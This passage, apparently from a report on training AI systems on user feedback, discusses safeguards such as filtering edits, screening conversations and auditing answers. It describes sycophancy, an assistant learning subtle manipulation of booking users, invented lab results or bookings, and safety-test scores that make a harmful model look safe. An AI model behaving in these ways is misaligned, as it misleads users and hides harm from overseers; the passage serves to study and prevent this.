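One safeguard is to filter the feedback before training. In evaluations based on particular users, the method of Jin and colleagues gained 23.4 points with a filter but only 2.5 without one. However, their filter was a reward model, which may favor agreeable answers, as users do. The large difference also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the users' complaints and how much from the reward model.

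A correction can be right and still be bad training data. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 medical notes that an AI system had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained information the system never had, such as a recent laboratory result. A model that learns to reproduce such edits learns to make up results. The database user might also correct a column name that the model had no way of knowing, and training on that correction could teach the model to guess column names.

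Jeong and colleagues removed these unsupported edits, along with edits that reflected one clinician's style. In tests on partly synthetic data, training on all edits increased unsupported content, while training on the filtered edits largely avoided this increase and kept much of the improvement. Filtering requires a record of everything the model was given, which a company may have for its own product but not for text that users bring in from elsewhere.

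Another safeguard is to have a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, but in the booking task the second model removed the obvious lies and left subtler attempts to talk users out of booking, which the assistant then learned. Adding ordinary safety data had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on standard safety tests, which could make a harmful model look safe.

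OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user ratings are good. Such tests would probably catch a broad change like the one in GPT-4o, but could miss behaviour that affects only 2% of users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, and the company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help when users discover an error later, such as a booking that doesn't exist, but not when they never check a wrong fact.

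A developer can look for those errors by auditing a random sample of answers that drew no complaint. In the hypothetical case above, 14% of those answers were wrong before training and 22% afterwards, although complaints fell. Auditing about 330 answers from each version would usually be enough to detect the change. The auditors must be able to recognise the errors, so auditing medical or legal answers would require experts, and auditing an agent's work would require a full record of its actions.
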